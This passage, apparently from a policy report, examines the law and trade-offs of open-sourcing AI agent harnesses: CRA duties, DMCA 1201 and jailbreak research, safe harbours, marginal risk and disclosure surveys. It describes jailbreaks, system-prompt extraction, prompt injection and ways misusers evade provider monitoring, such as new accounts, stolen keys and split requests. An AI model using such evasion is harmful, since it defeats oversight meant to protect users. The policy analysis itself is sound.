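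The CRA has a category between the hobbyist and the manufacturer, called the *open-source software steward*. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* defines it as an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that systematically supports open-source products intended for commercial use. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* gives the Linux, Apache and Eclipse foundations as examples. A steward has to document a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but it doesn't face the CRA's fines. A foundation that looked after a popular agent framework could be a steward. Its volunteers generally wouldn't be responsible themselves. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, on a draft of the guidance from March 2026, explains that having the technical right to change a project's code isn't enough to make someone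 responsible for it, because responsibility lies with whoever publishes and effectively controls the project.

The reporting duty applies when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty doesn't apply when a researcher shows in a sandbox that planted text can get an agent past its permission check, because nobody has attacked a user. The reports go to the authorities rather than the public, so outsiders won't automatically learn how often agents are attacked.

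A duty that starts in December 2027 may matter more for open frameworks. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component will have to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Currently, a company that builds on an MIT-licensed agent can fix its own copy without telling the maintainers, which leaves other users exposed.

### Breaking digital locks in the United States

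Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Anthropic's takedown notices after the Claude Code leak relied on a different part of the Act. Section 1201 hardly matters for an open-source harness, because no technical measure restricts access to its code. But if a vendor encrypted its harness, a researcher who decrypted it to read the permission rules could break the law even without giving anyone else a copy.

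Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs, provided the researcher uses a lawfully acquired device or has permission from the computer's owner or operator. A researcher looking for security flaws in an agent's encrypted harness on their own laptop could probably rely on it. A study of whether the agent gives discriminatory advice is harder to call security research, and a test on the vendor's servers without permission doesn't meet the condition.

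In 2023 Jonathan Weiss requested a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, and other supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, meaning research on harmful or undesirable outputs in general. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. The Register nevertheless recommended refusal in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

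The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright. She refused the exemption because section 1201 didn't seem to be what stood in the researchers' way. The supporters had described three kinds of barrier:

- Accounts: a banned researcher who opens a new account is still using valid login details, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
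- Rate limits: a program that waits longer between requests is complying with the limit. Switching internet addresses didn't appear to be circumvention either.
- Safeguards: the model processes a "jailbreak" prompt, one written to get around its safety training, in the same way as any other prompt. No lock has been broken.

The evidence pointed to the companies' control of their own services as the obstacle to research. Masterkey, a paper on generating jailbreak prompts automatically, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The image-generation company Midjourney banned a researcher who was documenting copyright problems. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Neither case showed any sign that section 1201 had played a part. Supporters spoke of a chilling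 effect, but they couldn't name a project dropped because of this law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register, agreed with most of this but supported an exemption. It thought that jailbreaking a system to reveal its hidden system prompt (the instructions placed before a user's text) would count as circumvention. The Register disagreed. The question matters for research on agents, because the system prompt is part of the harness and researchers want to know what it contains. If the harness is open, they can read the prompt in the source code.

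Although the Office refused the exemption, its opinion makes a section 1201 claim against someone who merely writes jailbreak prompts look weak. The opinion doesn't bind a court, and it rests on what the Office called a thin record. The Register also worried that an exemption might wrongly imply that such research was illegal without one. However, no exemption could have restored a researcher's account. The Office also quoted Longpre and colleagues' *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which explains that independent testing concentrates on Meta's models because researchers can download the weights and can't lose their accounts for testing them. This is fairly direct evidence that openness affects which systems people study, though it concerns models and not harnesses.

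For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the security-research exemption should continue until October 2030. Petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and supporters of the proposals that went forward have until 7 December to submit evidence. A concrete example, which was missing in 2024, would help anyone arguing for AI research.

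### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed one because AI companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who expose safety flaws. Longpre and colleagues had previously asked developers to commit to not taking legal action against good-faith research and not suspending the accounts used for it. Researchers need the second commitment because, as Longpre and colleagues wrote, legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions".

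Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne describes its 2022 version for ordinary security research as widely adopted. It is unclear whether any large model developer has adopted the AI version, so a researcher should check the developer's own policy before relying on the safe harbor's protection. According to *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide to the general version, research done for extortion isn't covered, and researchers should ask in advance about borderline cases.

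Public authorities can make such promises too. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy applies only to criminal charges, so a company can still sue. It is also limited to security research, so, as with the section 1201 exemption, it is unclear whether it covers studies of bias or harmful advice.

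A provider can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic's change to its subscription terms in February 2026 showed how quickly a provider can alter what outside tools may do. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority, and a law would be much harder to revoke. But a law that guaranteed access would have to specify who counts as a researcher and who pays for the computing. The Register raised similar concerns in 2024 about abuse and about the costs that unauthorised testing could impose on companies offering free or cheap services.

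Voluntary promises are worth having in the meantime. A researcher who kept a dated copy of a company's safe harbour, and stayed within its terms, would have a good defence if the company later sued over the tests, though the copy wouldn't help much if the company closed the researcher's account.

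## The arguments for and against releasing agent frameworks

Lighter legal duties for open-source software make sense only if releasing code usually does more good than harm. For agent frameworks, both sides mostly reuse arguments from older debates about publishing security tools and releasing model weights. Nobel and colleagues observe that policymakers and much of the academic literature have focused on weights. Some of these arguments apply to frameworks much better than others do.

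### The case for release

The most familiar argument for releasing an agent framework is that published code should end up safer than the same code kept private. Outsiders who can read and run the code will find some of the mistakes its programmers overlooked, and the programmers, or anyone with a fork, can then fix them.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 after six weeks of preparatory work. The more than 45 researchers and practitioners who took part concluded that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, decentralised fixes and culturally more varied oversight. The paper quotes CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that most security experts think publishing security tools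 that attackers can also use helps defenders more than it helps adversaries, who often get hold of them anyway. The convening's support for openness is unsurprising, because it grew out of a 2023 open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison". It also dealt mostly with open models and tools for filtering their output, so its conclusions apply to agent frameworks only by extension.

The best reply is that people don't necessarily read code just because they are allowed to. Some weaknesses of agents also lie largely outside the code. François and colleagues themselves list poor defences against prompt injection among the field's gaps. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Reviewers can limit the damage by adding restrictions to the harness, but the model may still obey the planted text. A fair test would compare open and closed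 harnesses with similar numbers of users on what share of serious flaws outsiders found, whether they needed the source code to find them, and whether the flaws were fixed before an attack. Counting reported flaws isn't enough, because a program that more people inspect will have more reports.

Release also lets other people repeat an experiment. An agent's results depend on its harness as well as its model, so outsiders can't fully check a result from a private harness. The original leaderboard for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs reported on GitHub, accepted every kind of agent, which made it hard to tell whether a high score came from the model or the harness. The SWE-bench team added a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs each model in mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration on the same 500 tasks. Each entry has a version number that identifies the exact code.

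One shared research harness is enough for comparing models, so a vendor could reply that it needn't publish its own. But a study of how often mini-SWE-agent deletes the wrong file is weak evidence of how often Claude Code does. The argument from reproducibility would be stronger if outside groups often reran agent studies and caught errors. If almost nobody reruns them, open code has contributed little to checking results.

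Another argument for release is that it gives safety features to groups that couldn't afford to build them. A small charity can't hire the skilled people needed to build a good sandbox, but if a large company publishes a harness with one, the charity can copy it for free. François and colleagues think developers who use open models need such features most, because most closed models already come with some content filters in the service. Tan and colleagues are less hopeful, pointing out that red-teaming and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteer projects can't count on, and that open systems are often less safe than closed ones as a result. It would help to know how many projects that build on an open harness keep its sandbox switched on.

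The last argument for release is that it gives users more control. Whoever writes a harness decides which models it can call, what it records and which actions it blocks. If only a few firms write harnesses and keep them closed, everyone else has to accept those decisions. Tan and colleagues warn that proprietary harnesses capture users' prompts, corrections and source code, and sometimes passwords or private documents, and give them no clear way to ask for deletion. With an open harness, users can see what data it sends and block it. They can also keep developing it without the original developer. Barbaste and colleagues report that a community fork of Aider continued its architectural development after the main project slowed in 2026.

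But the same few firms still control the best models, even when the harness is open. Tan and colleagues add that volunteers' work on open projects often benefits those firms. The argument that openness gives users independence is therefore stronger for the harness than for the agent as a whole. Google's move to a closed successor for Gemini CLI is a natural test. If forks of the old code still get security fixes in a few years, the open licence will have given users some lasting control.

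### When an open licence isn't enough

All four arguments assume that people can use the rights a licence gives them. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, question that assumption, though they don't oppose release. They borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that explains accidents by how equipment, people and organisations interact. They distinguish the properties of a release, such as its licence and files, from the actions people can take with it and the effects the developer hoped for. A release can have all the right properties and still fail to enable those actions or produce those effects.

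In one fictional example, an organisation releases a language model for a minority's dialect, with its weights, code and training data, under terms that let anyone change it. The organisation hopes to give the dialect's speakers more control over their technology. But the speakers may not know that "open source" means they can modify the model, or they may lack the money to do it. Someone else may own the training data, so the speakers can't remove texts from it. Even if local schools manage to adapt the model at first, they may depend on the original organisation to keep it running.

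Paris and Rismani draw five lessons from system safety that apply fairly directly to agent frameworks. Suppose a school district installs an MIT-licensed agent to answer parents' emails.

- Context: the district has the right to audit the code, but it employs nobody who can.
- Wider constraints: its purchasing rules may allow it to buy software but not to pay an outside auditor.
- Mental models: staff may think "open source" means that somebody has already checked the code.
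- Dependencies: the agent calls a closed model, which the provider can change at any time.
- Change over time: the volunteers who maintain the framework may lose interest after a year.

The licence is the same throughout, but the district has gained hardly any safety from it. Paris and Rismani offer a way to look for such failures, but no data on how often they happen. Their paper is still a good reason not to accept a licence as evidence of scrutiny. Anyone who claims that openness made a framework safer should be able to name people who inspected it and changes that followed.

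### Readable steps and hidden capability

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, but spoke only for himself. He thought the group should publish much more about language-model agents, including its test tasks, its results and the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He would also publish small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. He thereby answers a common objection to open-sourcing frameworks, that it speeds up AI progress, though he doesn't quite argue for open-sourcing them.

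One of Christiano's reasons is that such agents work in steps that people can read. AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, pursued a goal one step at a time, choosing steps that a person with that goal in mind would probably approve of. An overseer can follow these steps and intervene. A well-designed agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which Christiano thinks is less likely to be deceptive. He would therefore rather get that ability from the agent's design than from a larger model.

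Christiano's other reason is that capability can build up unnoticed. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, they leave many cheap improvements that someone could make all at once later, when the models are more powerful. Christiano calls this an "overhang". Working on agents today uses up some of those improvements early. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he finds anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. He also guesses that a day later on is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study.

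On those figures, the world loses one day now and regains half a day later, when a day is worth twice as much, so it breaks even. A later slowdown of 0.9 days would return the equivalent of 1.8 days, and no slowdown would return nothing. Better agents also attract investment to AI in general. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about improving agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to improve safety.

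He was much more confident about sharing information. Developers who underestimate a system take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to dangers they know about. People who build models already have a good sense of what those models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

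Critics who replied to the post doubted that agents would stay readable, because they expected companies to train models directly on long tasks, which would move more of the planning inside the model. He expected such training to add little. The project page *mini-swe-agent* has since given some evidence for the critics. It says that much of the special tooling its developers built for agents in 2024 is no longer needed because models have become more capable. If abilities move from the harness into the model, people can still read each command the agent runs, but they can learn less from it about the agent's plan.

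The argument about information doesn't require agents to be readable, so this objection doesn't undermine it. If agents become harder to read, outsiders arguably need published test results even more. Christiano's case would be stronger if such results often revealed abilities that developers or governments had missed and then led them to take precautions, and weaker if publishing agent designs mainly led competitors to build stronger agents sooner.

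### The case against release

Attackers can read published code too. A harness's permission rules list what it blocks, so an attacker can look for a harmful command that the list leaves out. Because many users update late, the attacker has time to use the gap even after the developers close it. Nobel and colleagues describe the more general worry that adversaries can exploit whatever developers share.

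Keeping the source private gives only limited protection against attackers, who can reverse-engineer a closed program such as Claude Code even if its terms forbid it. University researchers usually care about such terms, so secrecy may keep out more honest readers than criminals. The argument for secrecy would be stronger if investigators found many attacks that depended on details visible only in open source code, and few comparable attacks on closed harnesses.

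A developer also can't recall a release. If it discovers that a new feature mostly helps criminals, it can delete the repository, but everyone who copied the code still has it and keeps the right to use it. That permanence is a reason to wait before publishing, but keeping code private doesn't always prevent the same outcome. After the exposure of Claude Code's source in March 2026, a community project called Claw Code reimplemented its architecture in Python and Rust. Barbaste and colleagues report that the project gathered about 100,000 stars on GitHub within days. To judge how much a recall would help, one would want a case in which a developer withdrew a harmful framework and its use then fell.

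People who worry about forks argue that anyone with the source of an open harness can delete the approval prompt and share the result, so the safeguards don't bind the people most likely to cause harm. But most of these safeguards are meant to protect the user, not to stop a user who wants to do harm. An approval prompt guards against the agent's mistakes, and a sandbox protects the user's files if someone hijacks the agent. A malicious user doesn't need to make a fork, because Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, comes without a sandbox, and mini-SWE-agent's only built-in safety controls are limits on cost and steps. The objection would be more serious if forks that removed safeguards became popular and led to harm that the original wouldn't have allowed.

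A more worrying argument is that a better framework can improve every model that runs in it. Experiments that change only the framework find differences in what a model achieves. An open framework can run many models, including downloaded ones that nobody monitors, so one release might make all of them more capable at once. Christiano accepted this acceleration as a real downside.

Supporters of release reply that evaluators get the same improvement. Evaluators who test a model in a poor harness will underestimate what criminals can do with it in a good one. Closed development also doesn't keep ideas private for long. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight harnesses three months apart and found that OpenAI's Codex CLI had copied the names of Claude Code's hook events exactly, even though Claude Code is closed. A release would be clear evidence against openness if downloaded models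 became much better at harmful tasks soon afterwards and existing harnesses couldn't produce the same gain.

The final objection is that no one may be both able and obliged to prevent harm. Open-source licences generally disclaim liability, and a hobbyist who publishes a harness has few legal duties. If the agent then leaks a customer's records, the person who installed the harness may have had a duty to protect those records but not understood the settings well enough to do so. Tan and colleagues' point about underfunded volunteers supports this objection.

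This objection seems the strongest of the five, because it concerns careless users, who are far more numerous than attackers and tend to keep the default settings. But a company can sell a closed agent with dangerous defaults, and a foundation can maintain an open one carefully, so it isn't really an objection to publishing source code. Whoever deploys the agent also remains subject to ordinary law. Researchers could test the objection by comparing default settings and the time taken to release fixes across volunteer projects, company-run open projects and closed products. If the volunteer projects did worse, paying for maintenance would be a more direct remedy than closing the code.

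### Marginal risk

Several of these replies appeal to substitutes: if criminals can already get a similar tool, one more release changes less. *Marginal risk* makes this idea precise. It is the harm that occurs if the developer releases the framework minus the harm that occurs if it doesn't:

marginal risk = harm with release − harm without release

Harm without release isn't zero, because people who can't get this framework may use another one.

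The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups want an agent to help them break into company networks. If the developer keeps its new framework private, 90 groups use an existing framework or write their own, and 10 give up. If the developer releases it, 4 of those 10 build an agent. The new framework also works slightly better than the old ones, so each active group manages a few more break-ins.

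| | Without release | With release |
|---|---|---|
| Groups running an agent | 90 | 94 |
| Average break-ins per group per year | 2 | 2.1 |
| Total break-ins per year | 180 | 197.4 |

The marginal risk is 17.4 break-ins a year. The four extra groups account for 8 of them, at the old rate of 2 each, and the better software accounts for the other 9.4. If every group switched to the new framework, a journalist could accurately report that criminals had used it in 197 break-ins, even though the release caused only about 17 of them.

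Release can also prevent harm. If outside reviewers of the published code find flaws that attackers would otherwise have used to break into 25 of the companies running the framework, harm with release falls to 172.4 break-ins. The marginal risk becomes −7.6, meaning that release slightly reduces the number of break-ins.

The result depends heavily on what substitutes exist. If no similar framework existed and only 10 groups could write their own, there would be 20 break-ins without release and still 197.4 with it, before counting any that reviewers prevented. The marginal risk of releasing the same code would then be 177.4 break-ins, about ten times the earlier result.

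One reply to Christiano's post similarly argued that testing a dangerous kind of agent is easy to defend if hobbyists are about to build it anyway, but much harder if nobody else would have tried.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a guide to policy, because each release becomes a substitute for the next. If ten developers each release a framework that raises the average number of break-ins by 0.1, the average goes from 2 to 3, a 50% increase, although no single release looked very harmful. Nobody can fill in the table for a real framework, because police may learn which tool a criminal used but won't hear from the groups that gave up. Reports of misuse therefore can't establish marginal risk without some evidence about what the criminals would have done otherwise.

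### Withholding a program of 100 lines

There is good evidence that simple harnesses are easy to replace. The agent in mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code, and according to its project page, it needs only a little more code to connect to a model and a computer. It doesn't require a model with a special tool-calling interface, so it can run with practically any model.

The developers report that it solves more than 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Barbaste and colleagues list self-reported scores from spring 2026 of 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These figures come from different models and dates, so they can't show which harness is best. But they do suggest that an agent doesn't need a large harness to do this kind of work.

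An earlier comparison used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in both harnesses. In 2025 mini-SWE-agent's developers reported 65%, while Anthropic had reported 70% with a harness it never published. If both figures are right, Anthropic withheld about five percentage points of performance by keeping its harness private. However, the tasks come from public bug reports, so models may have seen some of them in training. Fixing one bug is also a fairly short job, and a good harness may matter more when an agent works for days.

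Withholding a basic agent loop achieves almost nothing, because programmers can write one themselves and other people can ask a model to do it. Barbaste and colleagues print a 90-line version for readers to copy. Ideas for agents also tend to occur to several people at once. Christiano noted that within two months of GPT-3's release, people had independently discovered several times how to make it reason step by step.

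Production frameworks add a great deal, but much of it has little to do with finishing the task. User interfaces and other client software make up about three-fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests. Codex CLI has rules for judging commands, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and sandboxes for three operating systems. OpenHands detects when an agent is stuck, for example because it keeps repeating a failing command. Several frameworks remember information between sessions or run many sub-agents at once.

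These additions don't all carry the same risk. A criminal has little use for approval prompts, so withholding them mainly hurts ordinary users. Easy interfaces could help criminals who can't program. Memory, error recovery and tools for coordinating many agents would be more useful to someone running a long or large attack, and they are harder to write well. A cautious developer could publish its permission system and sandbox but delay releasing an unusually powerful way to coordinate agents. The delay would help only if the feature were new. Codex CLI, OpenHands and OpenCode already publish code for running several agents, so one more ordinary version would add little risk.

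### Why weights are different

A framework needs a model, and the model's owner may still be able to intervene. Suppose a fraudster forks OpenHands, removes every approval step and connects it to Claude. Each request still goes to Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic can look for signs of fraud, refuse to answer or close the account. Changing the framework doesn't remove these controls. The fraudster might get around them by opening another account, stealing someone's key or splitting the work into requests that look innocent, but the controls still make a large operation more difficult and give investigators some records.

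If the fraudster downloads an open-weights model instead, the whole agent runs on the fraudster's own computers, so the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The fraudster can also train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Nobel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that its makers built on GPT-J, an open model.

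Model weights also have far fewer substitutes than frameworks, which usually have dozens of competitors. Tan and colleagues describe training runs that use thousands of processors for weeks or months, far more effort than writing a basic harness takes. The objection that a release can't be recalled is therefore much stronger for a powerful model than for most frameworks, because releasing the model may give people something they couldn't get elsewhere.

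The two kinds of release still affect each other. An open framework adds less risk while the most capable models are available only through services whose providers can monitor use and cut off misuse. As downloadable models improve, more people can combine them with open frameworks and avoid those controls. Nobel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models often trailed closed ones by less than six months. If that gap stays small, cutting off misuse will protect against only the newest capabilities, and only for a few months at a time. A developer deciding whether to release a powerful framework should therefore test it with the best downloadable models as well as with its own.

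Providers can use the same controls against safety researchers, even when the agent framework is open. They can't apply those controls to open weights that researchers run themselves, which is also why open weights are riskier to release.

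## Surveys of what developers release and disclose

Most arguments for releasing agent frameworks assume that outsiders can learn more about the safety of an open agent than of a closed one. Surveys that collect the same information about many products can check part of that assumption. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is one such survey, covering 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

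### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues had language models search for agents and started from the 95 candidates this produced. To be included, an agent had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, act on the world through tools and handle vague instructions. It also had to be popular or come from an important developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to do general-purpose work for people who can't program. This last requirement excluded libraries such as LangChain and coding-only assistants such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code was included because it can do general tasks by writing code.

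Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and how a user can stop it. Each of the seven handled the same fields for all 30 agents to keep the answers consistent, and a colleague reviewed every answer. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections, but the authors received substantive comments on only four agents.

Of the resulting 1,350 fields, 227 had no public information. Most of the gaps were in the eight fields about each product's safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, the results of safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of the other fields. Products for building business agents had the highest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by agents that operate a browser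 (60%) and chat products (44%).

Companies were much more willing to publish security certificates than safety test results. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customers' data. The same number disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The public may learn very little even when a named outside firm does the testing. For example, the security firm PacketLabs tested HubSpot's Breeze agents for weaknesses, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

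According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents had "frontier levels of autonomy", but developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The paper also found agent-specific system cards (developers' reports on a system's abilities and risks) only for these four.

That fraction is only approximate. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't on the Index's list of 30 products. Codex is on the list, but it is rated at levels 1 to 3 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user makes the decisions at level 1 and only watches at level 5. The card credited to Claude Code in its Index entry is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Opus 4.5. It is safer to conclude that very few developers publish tests of a whole agent, as opposed to the model inside it.

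The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer described a "widening gap" between the pace of deployment and that of safety evaluation. The two editions can't really show that the gap is widening, because their rules for including agents differed and only nine fields stayed the same.

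### Do open agents disclose more about safety?

Staufer and colleagues classify 23 of the 30 agents as fully closed. The other seven, whose developers publish a harness or framework, are Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Gemini CLI, n8n, Codex and WRITER's Action Agent. At most six of these releases meet the Open Source Definition, because n8n's licence restricts commercial use.

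The entries in the AI Agent Index allow a rough comparison of the safety disclosures of open and closed agents, though the paper doesn't make one itself. The *Codex* entry has information in six of the eight safety fields. OpenAI published a system card addendum specifically for Codex, and an outside company, Irregular, tested Codex's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, attack simulated networks and evade detection. The *Gemini CLI* entry also has information in six fields, but three of them only link to reports on the underlying Gemini models.

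Browser Use, which automates work on websites, has just two: a process for reporting vulnerabilities and a sandbox that the developer seems to recommend but not require. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry also rates it at the highest level of autonomy and records that it never prompts the user for approval. Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, which operates phones and computers by reading the screen, also has two, according to the Index's *Mobile-Agent* entry.

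| Agent | Harness | Model | Safety fields with information | Published safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | Closed | 8 of 8 | Section in a model's system card |
| Codex | Open | Closed | 6 of 8 | System card addendum for Codex |
| Gemini CLI | Open | Closed | 6 of 8 | Reports on the underlying models |
| Browser Use | Open | User chooses from several | 2 of 8 | None found |
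| Mobile-Agent | Open | Open | 2 of 8 | None found |

The 30 agents average 3.5 fields out of eight, so two of these open agents are well above average and two are below. Closed agents vary even more: Claude Code was the only product with information in every safety field, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer had information in just one. Openness therefore doesn't seem to predict disclosure very well.

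The developer seems to be a better guide to how much safety reporting to expect. Staufer and colleagues found the most extensive reporting at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The first three already publish safety reports on their models and can reuse them for their agents. Money alone doesn't explain the difference, since Alibaba is also wealthy but isn't among the four.

Counting filled fields is a crude measure. One of Mobile-Agent's two filled "safety" fields lists benchmarks of how well it operates screens, which are evidence of skill. An agent also gets credit in the field for known incidents when someone reports that it was involved in something bad. Claude Code's entry there is a cyber-espionage campaign. A product with no known incidents could therefore score at most seven.

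### What desk research misses

The annotators worked from documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents. They tried some products but ran no experiments, so the Index records that Claude Code has a sandbox, but the annotators didn't test whether it works. A company may also have run careful tests and kept the results private. The annotators therefore wrote "None found" when they found no information, and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature didn't exist. They searched in English and Mandarin, which may be unfair to companies that document their products in other languages.

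This method has a further limitation for open agents, because the annotators' materials didn't include source code. They could record "None found" for a permission rule that is in the harness code but not in the documentation.

An empty field is therefore easier to check for an open agent. Browser Use's entry lists no guardrails, and anyone who doubts that there are none can look for them in the repository. Someone with the same doubt about Manus can only test the product from outside or ask the company.

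The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, so it can't show how the most advanced developers control the agents that work on their own systems.

### How many agents are open?

A different sample was mostly open. Barbaste and colleagues studied July 2026 releases of eleven harnesses and needed a leaked copy of the source only for Claude Code. The other ten were Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have open-source licences, although Barbaste and colleagues count them among the four harnesses from model companies rather than the seven they call "open source".

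About nine in ten harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' survey have public code, compared with fewer than one in four agents in the Index. The difference comes mainly from how the authors selected products. Barbaste and colleagues wanted to read source code, so they had to choose mostly programs whose code they could get. Most of their harnesses are also tools for programmers, who like to inspect and modify what they use. The Index includes 13 business platforms, whose customers are more likely to ask for certificates than for source code. Neither share is an estimate for agents in general, so any citation of one should state which products it covers.

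Open and closed harnesses can also be combined in one product. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands can now run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable back ends. If a user picks Claude Code, the OpenHands interface is open but the program that does the work is closed. A survey that lists OpenHands simply as open source would describe the repository correctly but give a misleading picture of what that user is running.

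### From Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI

A product can also change category between surveys. Google released Gemini CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence on 25 June 2025, with a free tier. InfoQ's *Google Launches Gemini CLI* (2025) described it as a transparent tool that would bring the company's best model into programmers' terminals. Amplifying's *Gemini CLI* counted about 107,000 GitHub stars and 32 million installations by June 2026, though automated systems probably account for many of the installations.

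By then Google was already moving consumers to the closed Antigravity CLI and had documented how to migrate. The Apache-licensed code stayed available, and Barbaste and colleagues could still examine a July release. But consumers who migrated got a harness whose permission rules outsiders can't read.

Forks preserve only part of what those users had. Qwen Code, for example, doesn't keep Google's combination of harness and model. The university team from the earlier example could still repeat an experiment on Gemini CLI's approval prompts if it had access to the same model, but its results would apply less and less to the program that most of Google's customers use.

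Google's safety disclosures needn't change much. Three of the six safety fields filled in for Gemini CLI link to reports on models, and Google could reuse those links for a closed harness that runs the same models. The new product might then look about as transparent in the Index's safety fields as the old one, even though outside researchers would no longer have access to the code that determines which commands need approval.

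### Licences on model hubs

An "open" label isn't reliable evidence of a licence either. Gabriel Toscano, a master's student at Duke University whom the Open Source Initiative mentored, collected the licences and descriptions of about 20,000 models tagged "open" or "open source" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In a talk published in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), he reported that many had no licence, giving the share as about half in one place and nearly 60% in another. Apache 2.0 accounted for around 23%, followed by MIT.

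Users of a model without a licence have no stated permission, and they can't easily tell whether they need any because it is unclear how far copyright covers model weights. Toscano also found many models under Creative Commons licences, which were written for works such as texts and pictures. He considers them a poor fit for software because they lack clear rules on changing and redistributing it.

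Other developers write custom licences that use the language of open source but add restrictions. One of Qwen's licences grants the usual freedoms but limits use in products with more than 100 million active users, which will affect few researchers. The Llama 4 licence has a clause that, by Toscano's account, bans use within the European Union, a more serious restriction for universities there. DeepSeek and Grok licences refer to acceptable-use policies on separate web pages, which the companies can change later, so the rules could change between the time a researcher downloads a model and the time they publish results.

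Such terms easily get lost when people build on each other's work, and Toscano found that most models build on existing ones. Suppose a programmer adapts a Qwen model with the 100-million-user limit and uploads the result without a licence file. A second programmer packages it with an MIT-licensed harness and advertises an "open-source agent". The limit may still apply, but people who download the agent won't see it. Toscano's audit shows how this problem could arise. He has not yet measured how common it is, but he plans to track how often restrictions carry over correctly from one model to the next.

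His keyword search also brought in some irrelevant models, and his sample contains no harnesses. Harness developers may do better, because they publish ordinary code, for which standard licences and practices have existed for decades. But even careful researchers can call a harness open source when its licence isn't, as the Index did with n8n.

### Grading an agent part by part

Nobel and colleagues recommend grading each component of a release separately to avoid misleading labels. The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, marks the parts of a model's release as open, partly open or closed. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires a model's final weights and architecture under open terms, along with documents such as a model card and evaluation results. The middle class adds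 the code for training and running the model, and the highest adds the training data.

Codex doesn't reach even the lowest class, because OpenAI keeps the weights of its models private. The million lines of code in its harness don't affect this result. The framework has a row for supporting tools, but a good mark there can't make up for missing weights. Mobile-Agent would come much closer to qualifying for a class, because Alibaba released both the code and the model.

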